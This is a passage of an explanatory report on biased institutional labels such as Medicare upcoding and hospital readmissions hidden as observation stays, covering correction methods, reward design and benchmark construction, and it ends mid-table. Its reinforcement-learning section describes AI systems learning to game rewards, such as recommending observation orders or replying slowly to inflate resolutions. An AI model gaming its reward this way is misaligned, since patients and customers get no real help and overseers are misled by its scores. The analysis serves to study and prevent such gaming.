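Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, dropped the assumption that the decision-maker knows the cost. Medicare rarely penalises insurers for upcoding, so nobody can easily say what a false diagnosis costs them, and the cost may differ between a commercial insurer and a non-profit one. In the paper's model, an insurer reports the diagnosis rate *d* that maximises

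payment(*d*) − *λ* × cost(*d* − true rate)

The cost rises faster and faster as the reported rate moves away from the true one. *λ* (lambda) measures the insurer's reluctance to game, so an insurer with a low *λ* is more willing to exaggerate.

In the simplest version, the payment equals the reported rate and the cost is the square of the exaggeration. The insurer then reports its true rate plus 1 ÷ (2*λ*). Medicare sees only the total, and many combinations produce the same one. An insurer that reports a condition in 10% of its members could be in any of these positions:

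| True rate | Exaggeration | *λ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 5 |
| 5% | 5 points | 10 |
| 9% | 1 point | 50 |
| 10% | None | Infinite |

Without knowing the true rate, Medicare can therefore infer from the report alone only that *λ* is at least 5, the value it would have if every reported diagnosis were false.

Chang and colleagues show that ranking insurers by that lower limit can put them in the wrong order. The last row of the table shows their solution applied to the same example.

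| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate among its members | 5% | 12% |
| True *λ* | 10 | 30 |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lower limit on *λ* | 5 | 3.66 |
| Rate it would report for insurer 1's members | 10% | 6.7% |

Insurer 1 has doubled its rate and insurer 2 has added less than two points, yet insurer 2's limit is lower because its members are sicker. The limits would rank the insurers correctly if both reported on the same people. Chang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the insurer that would report the higher rate for the same members always has the lower *λ*.

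Two insurers never report on the same person at the same time, so the method has to estimate how their reports would differ. A model learns from all the data how each insurer's reports depend on a member's characteristics, then predicts what insurer 2 would have reported for insurer 1's members. Repeating this for every pair of insurers ranks them. The method needs insurers with overlapping kinds of members, and accurate data on everything that affects both a person's choice of insurer and their chance of a diagnosis. That accuracy is hard to ensure when the data include earlier diagnoses.

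The team simulated 20 institutions with 500 people each and checked how quickly an auditor who followed its ranking would find the five worst offenders. When the institutions served very different people, seven audits found 86% of these offenders on average, compared with 52% for a standard method that looks for unusual records. Ranking by reported rate alone could do worse than choosing at random. When the institutions served similar people, the team's ranking lost its advantage over the search for unusual records.

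The test on real Medicare data is much weaker. Few researchers can get private insurers' claims, so the team used 37,893 people in traditional Medicare and ranked US states by how readily their doctors and hospitals diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes. They compared the ranking with 104 facts about each state's health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, as the team expected, but only one of the five was statistically significant (correlation 0.29, P = 0.036). With 104 comparisons, about five would have P values below 0.05 by chance.

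Even a correct ranking can only help an auditor decide which insurers to examine first. It can't be used to correct the labels because it doesn't show how much each insurer exaggerated. The insurer at the top may have exaggerated by one point or by ten.

### Estimating how many diagnoses are false

Insurers say they report more illness because they screen and care for their members better, while MedPAC attributes billions of dollars a year in Medicare payments to insurers' more intensive coding. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to separate real changes in health from false reports. It uses the consequences of real illness, such as a higher risk of death, which a false diagnosis does not cause. If the members an insurer reports as having an illness do better than people with that illness normally do, some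 of them may not have it.

The misreporting rate is the share of reported cases in which the person does not have the condition:

misreporting rate = (*τ′* − *τ*) ÷ *δ′*

All three quantities on the right are differences in an outcome, here the risk of death. The first, *τ′*, is how much the condition should raise that risk in the kind of people the insurer reports as ill, estimated from records that nobody had a reason to falsify. The second, *τ*, is the difference in risk, in the insurer's own records, between people it reports as ill and similar people it does not. The third, *δ′*, is the effect the condition would have on the risk in the kind of people the insurer reports as healthy, estimated from the same records as *τ′*. It is included because the false cases come from people without the condition.

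Suppose the condition should raise the risk of death by 10 percentage points in both groups, but the insurer's records show a difference of only 7 points. The misreporting rate is then (10 − 7) ÷ 10, or 30%.

Counting people gives the same answer. Suppose the insurer reports 1,000 members as ill, but only 700 of them have the condition. If similar people die at a rate of 15% with the condition and 5% without it, 105 of the 700 and 15 of the other 300 will die. Those 120 deaths are 12% of the reported members, 7 points above the rate for members without the condition.

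If the insurer prevents the condition in some of its members, the number of true cases falls but the risk for each one stays the same, so the estimate is unaffected. Comparing diagnosis rates instead would mix the effects of prevention and misreporting.

The first test used the age, sex, education and marital status of 30,000 real credit card customers. The team simulated everything else, including whether each person had a job and whether they lied about it on a loan application. The estimates centred on the true misreporting rate at every level tested, from 0 to 20%, and stayed there when more applicants really found jobs. They became less precise when employment had little effect on the outcome, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The method is therefore most precise when researchers use the consequence that the condition affects most. The team generated the lies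 to match the method's assumptions, so this test shows that the calculation works but not that insurers behave as it assumes.

The team ran a test on real records of people who had switched from traditional Medicare to a private insurer. Each person's earlier diagnoses came from traditional Medicare, where the team assumed nobody had a reason to exaggerate, and the new diagnoses came from the insurer. The outcome was death within the year. As a check, they included two conditions that do not affect insurers' payments, so the misreporting rate for these should be about zero.

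The estimated misreporting rate was not significantly different from zero for either of the two conditions that don't raise payments, and it was clearly above zero for the two that do. One of these was malnutrition, which Medicare later removed from the payment formula. For the other, the team also estimated separate rates for five insurers, and two were significantly above zero. Simpler methods failed the check. One that ignored differences between patients indicated heavy misreporting even where insurers had nothing to gain, and one that compared diagnosis rates produced negative misreporting rates for all four conditions.

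This is better evidence than the ranking of states, but mild illness could produce the same pattern. Suppose an insurer's home visits find 300 real but mild cases, which raise the risk of death by 2 percentage points, and it also has 700 ordinary cases, which raise it by 10. The average effect is 7.6 points, so the formula would put the share of false diagnoses at 24% even though all of them are real. Insurers search hardest for conditions that raise payments, so the check on the other conditions would not reveal this error. Better treatment could cause the same error by making a real illness less deadly.

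Traditional Medicare may not be a clean comparison either. Its doctors leave some illnesses unrecorded, so some people without a diagnosis are ill, and the recorded cases may be unusually severe. These two problems bias the estimate in opposite directions. In the 2024 paper, several of the same researchers had also thought upcoding was possible in traditional Medicare, because providers there might gain from extra diagnoses.

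### When the record hides events

Both papers deal with inputs that an institution has exaggerated. In readmission data, the error is in the label, usually because the record leaves out a patient's return to hospital. Neither paper covers that case, so the rest of this discussion extends their reasoning to it and is not a published result.

For readmissions, Chang's method would have to be reversed to flag hospitals that record fewer of them among similar patients. Suppose two hospitals have patients of whom 20% would return after ordinary care. One prevents four returns per 100 patients, and the other records four returns per 100 as observation stays. Both report 16%, so the method would flag them equally, and it would flag a hospital that prevented five more strongly than either. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method attributes every difference to gaming and ignores the quality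 of care. This rules the method out for readmissions, because the penalty is meant to make hospitals reduce them by improving care.

The misreporting formula adapts more easily, but the false entries are now among the zeros. If every recorded readmission is real, and a return has the same effect on later deaths for everyone, then

share of zeros that hide a return = (true gap − recorded gap) ÷ true gap

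where each gap is the difference in later deaths between patients who returned and those who did not.

In this example, 200 of 1,000 discharged patients return, and the hospital records 20 of those returns as observation. Within a year, 20% of the patients who return would die, compared with 10% of the others. The 820 patients labelled 0 include the 20 hidden returns, so 84 of them would die (4 of the 20 and 80 of the other 800), or 10.24%. The recorded gap in death rates would be 9.76 points instead of 10, and the formula correctly gives 2.4% as the share of patients labelled 0 who did return (20 out of 820).

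Hiding a tenth of the returns moved the gap by only a quarter of a point, whereas inventing a tenth of the recorded returns would have shrunk it by a full point. Hidden cases have less effect because they are spread among a much larger group. Even a developer who knew the true gap exactly would need about 650,000 discharges to distinguish the effect of the hidden returns from chance at the usual 95% standard, which would take a hospital with 300 such discharges a year more than 2,000 years. Detecting the invented returns would take about 34,000 discharges.

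Hidden returns are also unlikely to be typical, because hospitals tend to put milder cases under observation. If 12% of those patients die instead of 20%, the formula finds only four of the 20 hidden returns. There is no obvious undistorted period from which to measure the true gap, since some returning patients were already under observation before the readmissions law.

Developers do not need this method for observation stays, because outpatient claims show them directly. It might help where an event leaves no other record, but only if the dataset is very large and the hidden events resemble the recorded ones.

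### Checking a random sample

Reviewers can avoid most of these assumptions by establishing the true outcome themselves. Suppose that records for 10,000 discharges show that 15% of patients returned. Reviewers who do not work for the hospitals choose 500 of these patients at random, phone them or their families, and check claims from every hospital in the region. The records show 75 returns among the 500, but the reviewers find 95. The records are therefore missing 4 percentage points, and the best estimate for all 10,000 is 19%:

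estimate = average of all the records + average of (truth − record) in the sample

The margin of error is about two points. Most of it comes from the correction, which rests on only 20 hidden returns. If the reviewers had found 26 hidden returns and six false ones, the correction would still be 4 points, but the margin would be slightly wider because more of the records would be wrong.

The developer could also ignore the records and use the sample alone, which gives 19% with a margin of 3.4 points. To match the precision of the combined estimate, the reviewers would have to check about 1,700 patients instead of 500. The biased records are still useful because they agree with the truth for most patients.

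Statisticians call the general form of this method prediction-powered inference. In its usual form, a model's predictions take the place of the hospital's records. A language model might classify 10,000 medical notes, for example, while doctors read 500 of them. The estimate is right on average however poor the predictions are, because the sample measures their average error and the formula removes it. Poor predictions only widen the margin. To limit that cost, the developer can multiply the predictions by a weight *w* in both parts of the formula:

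estimate = *w* × average of all the predictions + average of (truth − *w* × prediction) in the sample

Setting *w* = 1 gives the formula above, while *w* = 0 removes the predictions and leaves the sample average. The developer chooses the *w* that gives the narrowest margin, and this *w* will be close to 0 if the predictions are nearly useless.

### From a corrected rate to a corrected model

A corrected average does not say which of the other 9,500 labels are wrong. To use the sample in testing or training, the developer can correct the model's error in the same way:

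corrected error = error on all the records + (error on the truth − error on the records, both in the sample)

In the earlier example of two equally sick groups, the model trained on incomplete records had the better Brier score. But when both models are scored against what happened to the patients, it does worse than the correct model, with a score of 0.162 against 0.160 (lower is better). On average, the correction ranks the two models correctly. With 2,000 records and 500 reviews, however, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 0.002, as large as the difference. A sample big enough to correct a rate may therefore be too small to choose between two similar models. Training is harder still, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the data from 500 patients.

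Correcting for differences between groups also requires larger samples. In that example, the records missed 1 percentage point of returns in group A and 6 in group B. A single correction of 3.5 points would turn the recorded rates of 19% and 14% into 22.5% and 17.5%, when the true rate is 20% in both. The developer therefore has to calculate a correction for each group, and 250 reviews in group B would leave a margin of error of about three points.

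Reviewers can use their time better by checking more patients where they expect more errors, as long as they record each patient's chance of selection. If they check one in ten patients at suspect hospitals and one in fifty elsewhere, the calculation counts each reviewed patient as ten patients at the suspect hospitals and as fifty elsewhere. A ranking like Chang's could help identify hospitals likely to have more false diagnoses. If the ranking is wrong, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

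The method cannot correct errors that the reviewers miss. If they rely on the hospital's own notes, they will miss anything the hospital left out. The English police inspectors who checked crime recording could find reports that officers had ignored, but not crimes that victims never reported. Phoning patients can also miss cases, because those who don't answer may be the ones back in hospital. If reviewers miss a fifth of the hidden returns, the correction falls from 4 points to 3.2, and the margin of error does not reflect the shortfall. If the hospital knows in advance which patients the reviewers will choose, it could also record those cases more carefully than the rest. The simplest safeguard is to draw the sample after the hospital has submitted its claims.

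A correction also goes out of date. In the data from Sabbatini and colleagues, returns under observation became more common over time. A developer who measured the gap in 2009 and kept adding the same correction would have missed more than a third of the patients who returned only under observation in the penalty period.

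## What happens when such labels are used as rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers or actions, and each is given a score called the reward. Training makes high-scoring choices more common. If the reward comes from an institution's records, the model may learn to improve the record instead of the outcome. A prediction model trained on the same records would only copy the errors already in them.

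### Follow-up calls or observation orders

Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients return within 30 days, and the hospital records every return as a readmission. An AI system can recommend either of two changes. Nurses can phone patients after discharge, which cuts returns to 17%. Or doctors can place 30% of returning patients under observation, which changes nothing for the patients but cuts the recorded rate to 20% × 0.7, or 14%.

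| Policy | True returns | Recorded readmissions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 20% | 0.800 |
| Follow-up calls | 17% | 17% | 0.830 |
| Observation | 20% | 14% | 0.860 |
| Both | 17% | 11.9% | 0.881 |

The reward is 1 for each patient without a recorded readmission and 0 for the others. If the system can make only one change, it will choose observation, which helps no one. The calls prevent only 15% of returns, and they would have to prevent more than 30% to earn a higher reward.

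If the system can choose both, patients still benefit from the calls, but the calls add less to the reward. The calls raise the average reward by 0.030 on their own, but by only 0.021 when doctors place 30% of returning patients under observation, because some of the returns the calls prevent would not have counted anyway. If the reward also included the cost of the nurses' time, the system might drop the calls.

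A system that cannot influence billing status has fewer ways to exploit the record, but it could still direct the calls to patients whose returns the hospital is most likely to record as readmissions.

### Learning from old records

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from logs of past decisions, so the system can learn that placing patients under observation raises its reward without trying it. Suppose one hospital phoned 1,000 patients and recorded 170 readmissions, while another placed returning patients under observation and recorded 140 readmissions among 1,000 similar patients. An algorithm that compares the two logs will rate the second hospital's policy higher.

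Logs of individual orders are even more misleading. Among patients who come back, every inpatient order produces a recorded readmission and no observation order does. An algorithm that treats the order as an action would estimate that observation always prevents readmission.

Researchers have trained systems on similar logs. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025) describes a system that learns which of nine steps a care coordinator should take, such as how to contact a patient and how often. The reward is negative after an unplanned event such as an emergency visit or an inpatient admission. Because emergency visits count too, sending patients home instead of admitting them improves the reward less. But a patient who needs care and stays away still counts as a success.

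### What wrong rewards cost

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) measures how much wrong rewards can harm a model. It studies MedCalc-Bench, a public test in which a model reads a patient description and calculates a medical score. One of the 55 scores is LACE, which estimates the risk of death or readmission after discharge.

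AI produced many of the test's reference answers. GPT-3.5 matched patients to scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each description, and scripts applied the formulas. Ye and colleagues found errors at every step. One question involved a correction for high blood sugar, but the patient had low blood sugar. In another case, GPT-4 seems to have mistaken haemoglobin for albumin. The script for a coma score counted one component twice.

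To estimate how common such errors were, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate all 1,047 test answers five times each, without seeing the originals. The team generally kept an answer if at least four runs agreed, which left 887. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and the model flagged another 66 cases because the description lacked enough information or did not suit the score. At least 27% of the original test labels were therefore probably wrong or impossible to calculate. A separate AI review of the original answers flagged almost the same share.

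Three physicians on the team then answered 50 of the questions on which the original and recalculated labels disagreed most. Their answers matched the recalculated label in 37 cases and the original label in 10.

The team trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on the same 4,593 questions with the same settings. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recalculated ones.

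| Accuracy on | Trained on original labels | Trained on recalculated labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions answered by physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 questions with recalculated answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies had started at 28% on the physicians' questions. The copy trained on the original labels still improved, but by less than half as much as the other.

The 13.5 percentage point gap is larger than we should expect on typical questions, because the team chose the 50 cases for their disagreement. The gap on the larger set is smaller, but that comparison favours the copy trained on recalculated labels, because the process that produced those labels also produced the test answers. On three other medical tests, two of them newer versions of MedCalc-Bench, the advantage was only about one point.

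An AI labelling process made these errors without any financial incentive, so the experiment measures how much wrong rewards harm training, not how incentives affect labels. The model's answers also could not change the labels, whereas a system that influences hospital orders could create new errors. But some of the errors were systematic, like a hospital's. A script that counts a component twice does so for every patient, and a model can learn to do the same.

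### Rewards from hospital records

One language model has been trained directly on the codes that determine hospitals' income. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) introduced DRG-Sapphire, which reads a summary of a hospital stay and assigns it to one of more than 700 diagnosis-related groups (DRGs). Medicare bases its payment for the stay on this group, and a major complication often puts the patient in a higher-paying one. During training, the model was rewarded for matching the group in the hospital's records. It matched the recorded group in 54.8% of test cases, slightly more than the best earlier model.

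Suppose a patient's notes support only a minor complication, but the hospital billed for a major one. A model gets the full reward for repeating the hospital's error and loses some or all of it for choosing the group the notes support. Four physicians in hospital leadership roles reviewed the model's reasoning in 30 cases and gave it a median rating of 4 out of 5 for accuracy. Their review did not establish whether the hospital's billing was justified across the training data.

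Researchers have also used readmission as a reward. *Toward Better EHR Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained a language model to predict death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a model that generates a patient's likely future record, event by event. The model earned a reward when its generated record matched the real one on whether the patient had a new inpatient admission within 30 days. Emergency department visits were separate events and did not count.

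These models only predict the record, so they can copy a hospital's errors but not add to them unless staff act on the predictions.

A model can earn most of its reward by always predicting the most common outcome, even when nobody acts on its predictions. About four in five patients in Xiao's full training data had no readmission, so always predicting "no" would earn 80% of the possible reward. When the team trained on these data, the model tended to predict "no", and its C statistic fell from 73.9% to 71.4%. Training on equal numbers of readmitted and other patients raised it to 75.2%. The team could find and correct this because the imbalance was visible in the labels. Returns to hospital recorded as observation stays would not be visible there, and the evaluation included no clinical verification.

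### Support agents paid per resolution

In customer support, the same company may define success, train the model and charge for each success. Intercom charges $0.99 per "resolution" for its AI support agent, Fin. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution means that the customer confirms the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A Fin pricing page counts 24 hours of silence as leaving. Intercom therefore charges when a frustrated customer gives up, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person.

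Other vendors use different rules. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a 72-hour wait, after which an AI evaluation must find the agent's reply relevant. TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem* reports prices from $0.50 to $2.00 per resolution and notes that vendors have no common standard for what counts as a resolution.

According to VentureBeat, Intercom also trained its Fin Apex 1.0 model with reinforcement learning based on real resolution outcomes. The model resolved 73.1% of customers' issues, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4. Fin handles more than two million conversations a week, so two extra percentage points would bring in about $40,000 a week at the standard price, whether or not the additional customers got the help they needed.

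In early 2026, Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, described the training on the podcast Chain of Thought. Intercom built a separate model to estimate whether an answer would resolve a customer's question, and uses that estimate as part of the reward. Other parts of the reward depend on the answer's length and format and on evaluations by other language models.

Before releasing a new model, Intercom sensibly tests it on real customers and separates "hard" resolutions, in which the customer confirms that the answer helped, from "soft" ones, in which the customer just leaves. Hard resolutions are about 30% to 40% as common as soft ones. Soft resolutions should rise, but hard ones must not fall, because then Intercom might be building what Reid calls a "deflection machine". Fin now advertises that its newest model, Apex 2.0, increased confirmed resolutions by 8.6% over Apex 1.0. Confirmed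 resolutions are a stricter measure than the one Intercom bills for.

But confirmations can also rise even when answers are no better. Reid said that slower replies almost always lead to more resolutions, including hard ones, perhaps because customers think the agent has done more work. Longer answers take more time to produce, so they can seem more helpful than they are. A model trained on live resolutions could learn to write longer answers just because they arrive more slowly.

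Intercom itself warns buyers about vendors that grade their own work. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* calls this an "inherent conflict of interest", especially when the grade determines what the buyer pays. It recommends that buyers ask how many customers return with the same problem within 24 or 48 hours.

That check misses people who return through another channel. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026) asked on Intercom's forum whether anyone had compared Fin's resolutions with later emails and phone calls. By late November, nobody in the thread had reported doing so. One company with about 2,000 conversations a month had audited Fin's resolutions and typically found only a handful in which the person was still struggling. This is mildly reassuring, but it is a single account, and reading a conversation may not reveal why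 someone stopped replying.

Developers can use simulated customers instead of business records as a source of rewards. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a simulated user rates its satisfaction at the end of each conversation, and that rating is the main reward. Vendor billing doesn't affect the rating, but the agent may learn to raise it in ways that would not help a real customer.

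### Adding a second record

In the hospital example, suppose an organisation with no stake in the penalty also counts every return to a hospital bed. The developer can combine that organisation's count with the hospital's record in different ways. Lower rates earn more reward.

| Policy | Hospital's record | Independent count | Average of the two | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up calls | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
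| Observation | 14% | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| Both | 11.9% | 17% | 14.5% | 17% |

Averaging the two rates gives calls and observation the same score. If the independent count has more than half the weight, calls score better. But adding observation to the calls still improves the score as long as the hospital's record has any weight. Using the higher of the two rates instead of a weighted average removes that gain.

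In practice, the independent source will miss some returns too, so the developer can label a patient 1 if either source shows a return. If the independent source misses one return in ten, regardless of billing status, the observation policy lowers the combined rate only from 20% to 19.4%, and calls remain the better choice.

The second source has to be independent in practice, so that the same trick can't raise both measures. Intercom's hard and soft resolutions both come from the same conversation, and slower replies can raise both, so using one to check the other does not protect against an AI that learns to reply slowly.

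### Keeping an outcome out of the reward

A developer can also leave an outcome out of the reward and use it only to check the result. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, with a support agent for a referral programme at T-Tech. They wanted more conversations to close without a human operator, but they did not reward the agent for closing them, because a conversation may close without being resolved.

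Instead, the main part of the reward combined two measures. Precision is the share of factual claims in the agent's answer that the evidence it looked up supports. Coverage is based on how many of the verified claims in a human operator's reply also appear in the agent's answer. Ignoring smaller credits and penalties, the formula is

reward = precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage)

Earlier versions of the reward show why both parts matter. When the team rewarded coverage alone, an AI judge flagged 76.7% of the agent's text answers for unsupported claims or similar faults, because the reward did not penalise such claims. Rewarding precision alone reduced the flagged share to 24.8%, but the share of responses that addressed the customer's need fell from 86.8% to 61.8%. With the final reward, the judge flagged 8.6% of answers, and 71.5% of responses addressed the need.

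The team then compared the agent with the company's existing bot in a randomised test of about 17,500 conversations per group.

| Outcome | Existing bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer made contact again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewers found at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

Repeat contact fell, and so did the error rate among the conversations that professional assessors reviewed. If the agent had been closing conversations by putting customers off, repeat contact would probably have risen. T-Tech was testing its own product, but these results are still much better evidence than the closure rate alone.

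Agents with similar closure rates can differ in how often they make critical errors. In an earlier trial, two versions of the agent closed 82.2% and 84.4% of conversations, but assessors found critical errors in 3.1% of the first version's conversations and 0.9% of the second's.

An outcome that isn't part of the reward can still become a less reliable check if developers keep choosing the version that scores best on it. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that using the same offline test repeatedly may have made their results on it too optimistic.

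For a hospital, this check could be quite small. If independent reviewers followed up 500 patients under the observation policy, they would expect to find 100 returns where the record showed 70. That gap of 6 percentage points would have a margin of error of about two points, so 500 patients would be enough to reveal the problem. Showing that calls lower the true return rate from 20% to 17% would take more patients, about 2,600 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

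### Limiting what the model can learn

Developers often limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its starting behaviour. A common method subtracts a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between the old and new behaviour. For a choice between two actions, the policy that does best under this penalty is

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward ÷ *β*)

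where *β* (beta) is the strength of the penalty. In the hospital example, observation earns 0.03 more than calls. The table shows how often the trained system would choose observation over calls.

| Share choosing observation before training | Weak limit (*β* = 0.01) | Strong limit (*β* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 7% |
| 50% | 95% | 57% |
| 80% | 99% | 84% |

A strong limit works well if the system rarely chose observation at first, but it does little if the system started by imitating hospitals where observation was already common. Training moves the system towards observation however strong the limit is. The limit would also slow improvements in care.

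The best version of DRG-Sapphire learned the hospital's billing groups directly from 90% of the data before reinforcement learning began. Keeping the model close to that starting point during reinforcement learning would preserve any billing errors it had already learned.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) limits the available actions instead. A language model trained on clinicians' past decisions proposes treatments, and a second model chooses among them based on the expected outcome. This helps exclude treatments that clinicians would not use, but it would not exclude observation orders, which are a normal part of hospital care. A developer worried about such orders would have to stop the system from influencing billing status at all.

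### Paying for accurate records

The remaining option is to change what the recorder gains from a false entry. Intercom does this to a small extent by cancelling the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. But a refund only takes back what the vendor earned, so if one in ten wrongly counted resolutions is refunded, the vendor still earns an average of $0.89 on each. Removing that gain would require a penalty of $9.90, including the refund, for each one discovered.

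A penalty for false resolutions alone could also lead a vendor to hand over conversations that its agent could have resolved. Instead, an outside reviewer could check a random sample, and the buyer could pay the vendor for each record that proves correct, whether it was marked resolved or unresolved. The payment has to outweigh the gain from a false entry. If the reviewer checks one conversation in 50, the vendor has to receive at least $49.50 more for a correct record in the sample than for a false one.

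This becomes impractical when a single entry is worth a lot. In the earlier example, each excess readmission added about $51,000 to a hospital's fine. If relabelling a return saved the hospital that much, and reviewers checked one return in 50, the difference would have to be more than $2.5 million per case. It would be cheaper to have someone else record the outcome, as New York did when it moved exam marking out of pupils' own schools.

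## How can a benchmark be built from records like these?

A benchmark is a shared set of test cases with reference answers, which developers use to compare models. If the answers come from hospital records, every team that uses the benchmark scores its models against the same recording errors.

### Benchmarks already in use

One of the most widely used sources is MIMIC, a free collection of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its current version, MIMIC-IV, covers more than 350,000 patients from 2008 to 2022, according to *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset* (Barlas, 2025).

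In a common test, a model reads a patient's discharge summary and predicts which diagnosis codes the hospital assigned. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) uses 122,304 MIMIC-IV summaries with 16,155 different codes, and counts a code as correct only if it exactly matches the hospital's. MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* page describes the codes as the diagnoses the hospital billed for, chosen by trained staff who read the signed notes. A developer can learn from it who recorded the labels and why, but the page does not mention that a more serious diagnosis can raise the payment for a stay. Barlas concludes that MIMIC-IV needs fuller documentation of who and what its data represent.

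The hospital's coders also worked from the full chart, including documents that MIMIC does not release. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) points out that many codes therefore have no support in the public text, and a model loses points for reasonably leaving them out.

Models also lose points when their coding style differs from that of the people who wrote the answers. Shing and colleagues tested four methods on five datasets, one of them from MIMIC-IV, and the methods' average scores ranged from 39 to 49 out of 100. When the team gave the methods a description of how each dataset was coded, the average scores rose to between 52 and 56, and the simplest method moved from third place to joint first. The original ranking therefore partly reflected how closely each method's style already matched the answers. The descriptions did not help on the MIMIC-IV dataset, perhaps because the team had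 designed them for outpatient visits.

Readmission is another common task. It is one of 15 in EHRSHOT, a benchmark built from the records of 6,739 Stanford patients, which *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026) used to test language models. In *REACT-LLM* (2025), models predict whether an intensive-care patient will be readmitted within 30 days. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) uses MIMIC-III, an older version of MIMIC, and describes the task as estimating the likelihood of the patient "returning to hospital". Because MIMIC covers one hospital, a patient readmitted elsewhere counts as not having returned. MIMIC-III ends in 2012, so the readmission penalties hardly affect it, but MIMIC-IV includes years before and after they began.

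MIMIC-IV lists observation stays in the same table as inpatient ones. MIMIC (2022), a technical guide to the data, lists nine admission types, four of which have "observation" in their names. A label called "30-day readmission" may be broad and count every later stay in the table, or it may exclude the observation types, which brings it closer to Medicare's.

EHRSHOT also tests whether models can predict new diagnoses within a year. This can partly measure how soon a doctor will record an illness the patient already has. In UK Biobank, Jeong and colleagues found that 48% of people first recorded as having diabetes in the year after they joined already had blood values in the diabetes range when they joined.

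Researchers can add errors when they turn records into labels. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) audited a set of 29,083 MIMIC chest X-rays labelled with eight diagnoses in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*. They found that the labels came from a keyword search of the billing codes for one hospital stay per patient and had been copied to all of that patient's X-rays. Only 36% of the X-rays carried the labels of their own stay. The search for "lung cancer" had matched cancer anywhere in the body, and only 14% of the patients with that label had a cancer that started in the lung or bronchus. The most common match for "fracture" was a code for osteoporosis without a current fracture.

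### Building a readmission benchmark

Suppose a research group can obtain claims for 200,000 discharges from 40 hospitals between 2010 and 2024, and wants to know which models best predict which patients will need a hospital bed again.

The group first defines the true outcome as an unplanned return to a hospital bed, at any hospital, within 30 days of leaving one, regardless of how either stay was billed. Otherwise, users are likely to adopt Medicare's count without noticing what it leaves out. The definition takes little work to write, but it rules out data from a single hospital. The group also has to decide how to count patients who die at home. It can record death as a separate outcome so that these patients are not counted as having stayed well.

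The group then records the type of each return: inpatient, observation, planned, or an emergency visit that ended with the patient going home. It also includes first stays under observation. Users can combine these types into Medicare's label, the broader label or a count of days in acute care. A return still appears in the records if its billing status changes. The group must also obtain outpatient claims and match them to the right patients.

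Each rule change goes into a dated log, so that users do not mistake a change in recording for a change in patients. For these data, the log might begin like this:

| Date | Change | Possible effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Congress passes the readmissions law | Hospitals start preparing for penalties |
| January 2011 | Claim form gains room for more diagnoses | Patients look sicker |
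| October 2012 | Penalties begin | Hospitals gain from a label of 0 |
| October 2013 | Two-midnight rule | Some short stays change status |
| October 2015 | New diagnosis codes and a wider pneumonia group | Inputs and patient groups change |
| Third quarter of 2016 | Guidance to list COPD before a lung infection | Patients move from the pneumonia group to COPD |

The log needs both the date hospitals learned of a rule and the date it took effect, because readmissions fell fastest before the penalties began. Someone has to read Medicare's new rules every year to keep the log up to date.

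The next decision is how to separate training data from test data. In the X-ray benchmark, a random split meant that 77% of the test images had other images of the same patient in the data used to develop the models. Bui and colleagues built a lookup table that copied the label from an earlier image with the same patient data. It scored 0.717, almost as high as the best model's 0.737, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missed cases more than false alarms. Models that used only the patient data scored 0.930 on patients they had seen before and 0.322 on new ones, slightly below the 0.335 that labelling every new patient as ill would have scored.

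The group therefore keeps all of a patient's stays on one side of the split. It also holds back ten whole hospitals, because a model can learn which hospitals make heavy use of observation, and it trains only on discharges before October 2015. That leaves four kinds of test data:

| | Before October 2015 | After October 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals used in training | New patients, familiar conditions | Effect of later changes |
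| Hospitals held back | Effect of moving to a new hospital | Both effects |

A fall in the score in the right-hand column suggests that patients, care or recording changed over time, but it does not show which. This design leaves less data for training and makes the results less certain, since scores from ten hospitals depend on which ten the group chose.

Developers cannot split MIMIC-IV, a dataset from one hospital, at October 2012 because its dates are shifted for each patient to protect privacy. Two patients with the same admission year in the data may have come in different years, according to PhysioNet, the site that hosts it. Developers can only place patients in broad groups of years.

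The group publishes each model's score under both Medicare's definition and the broader one. In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients return to a hospital bed, 170 of them as inpatients and 30 under observation.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
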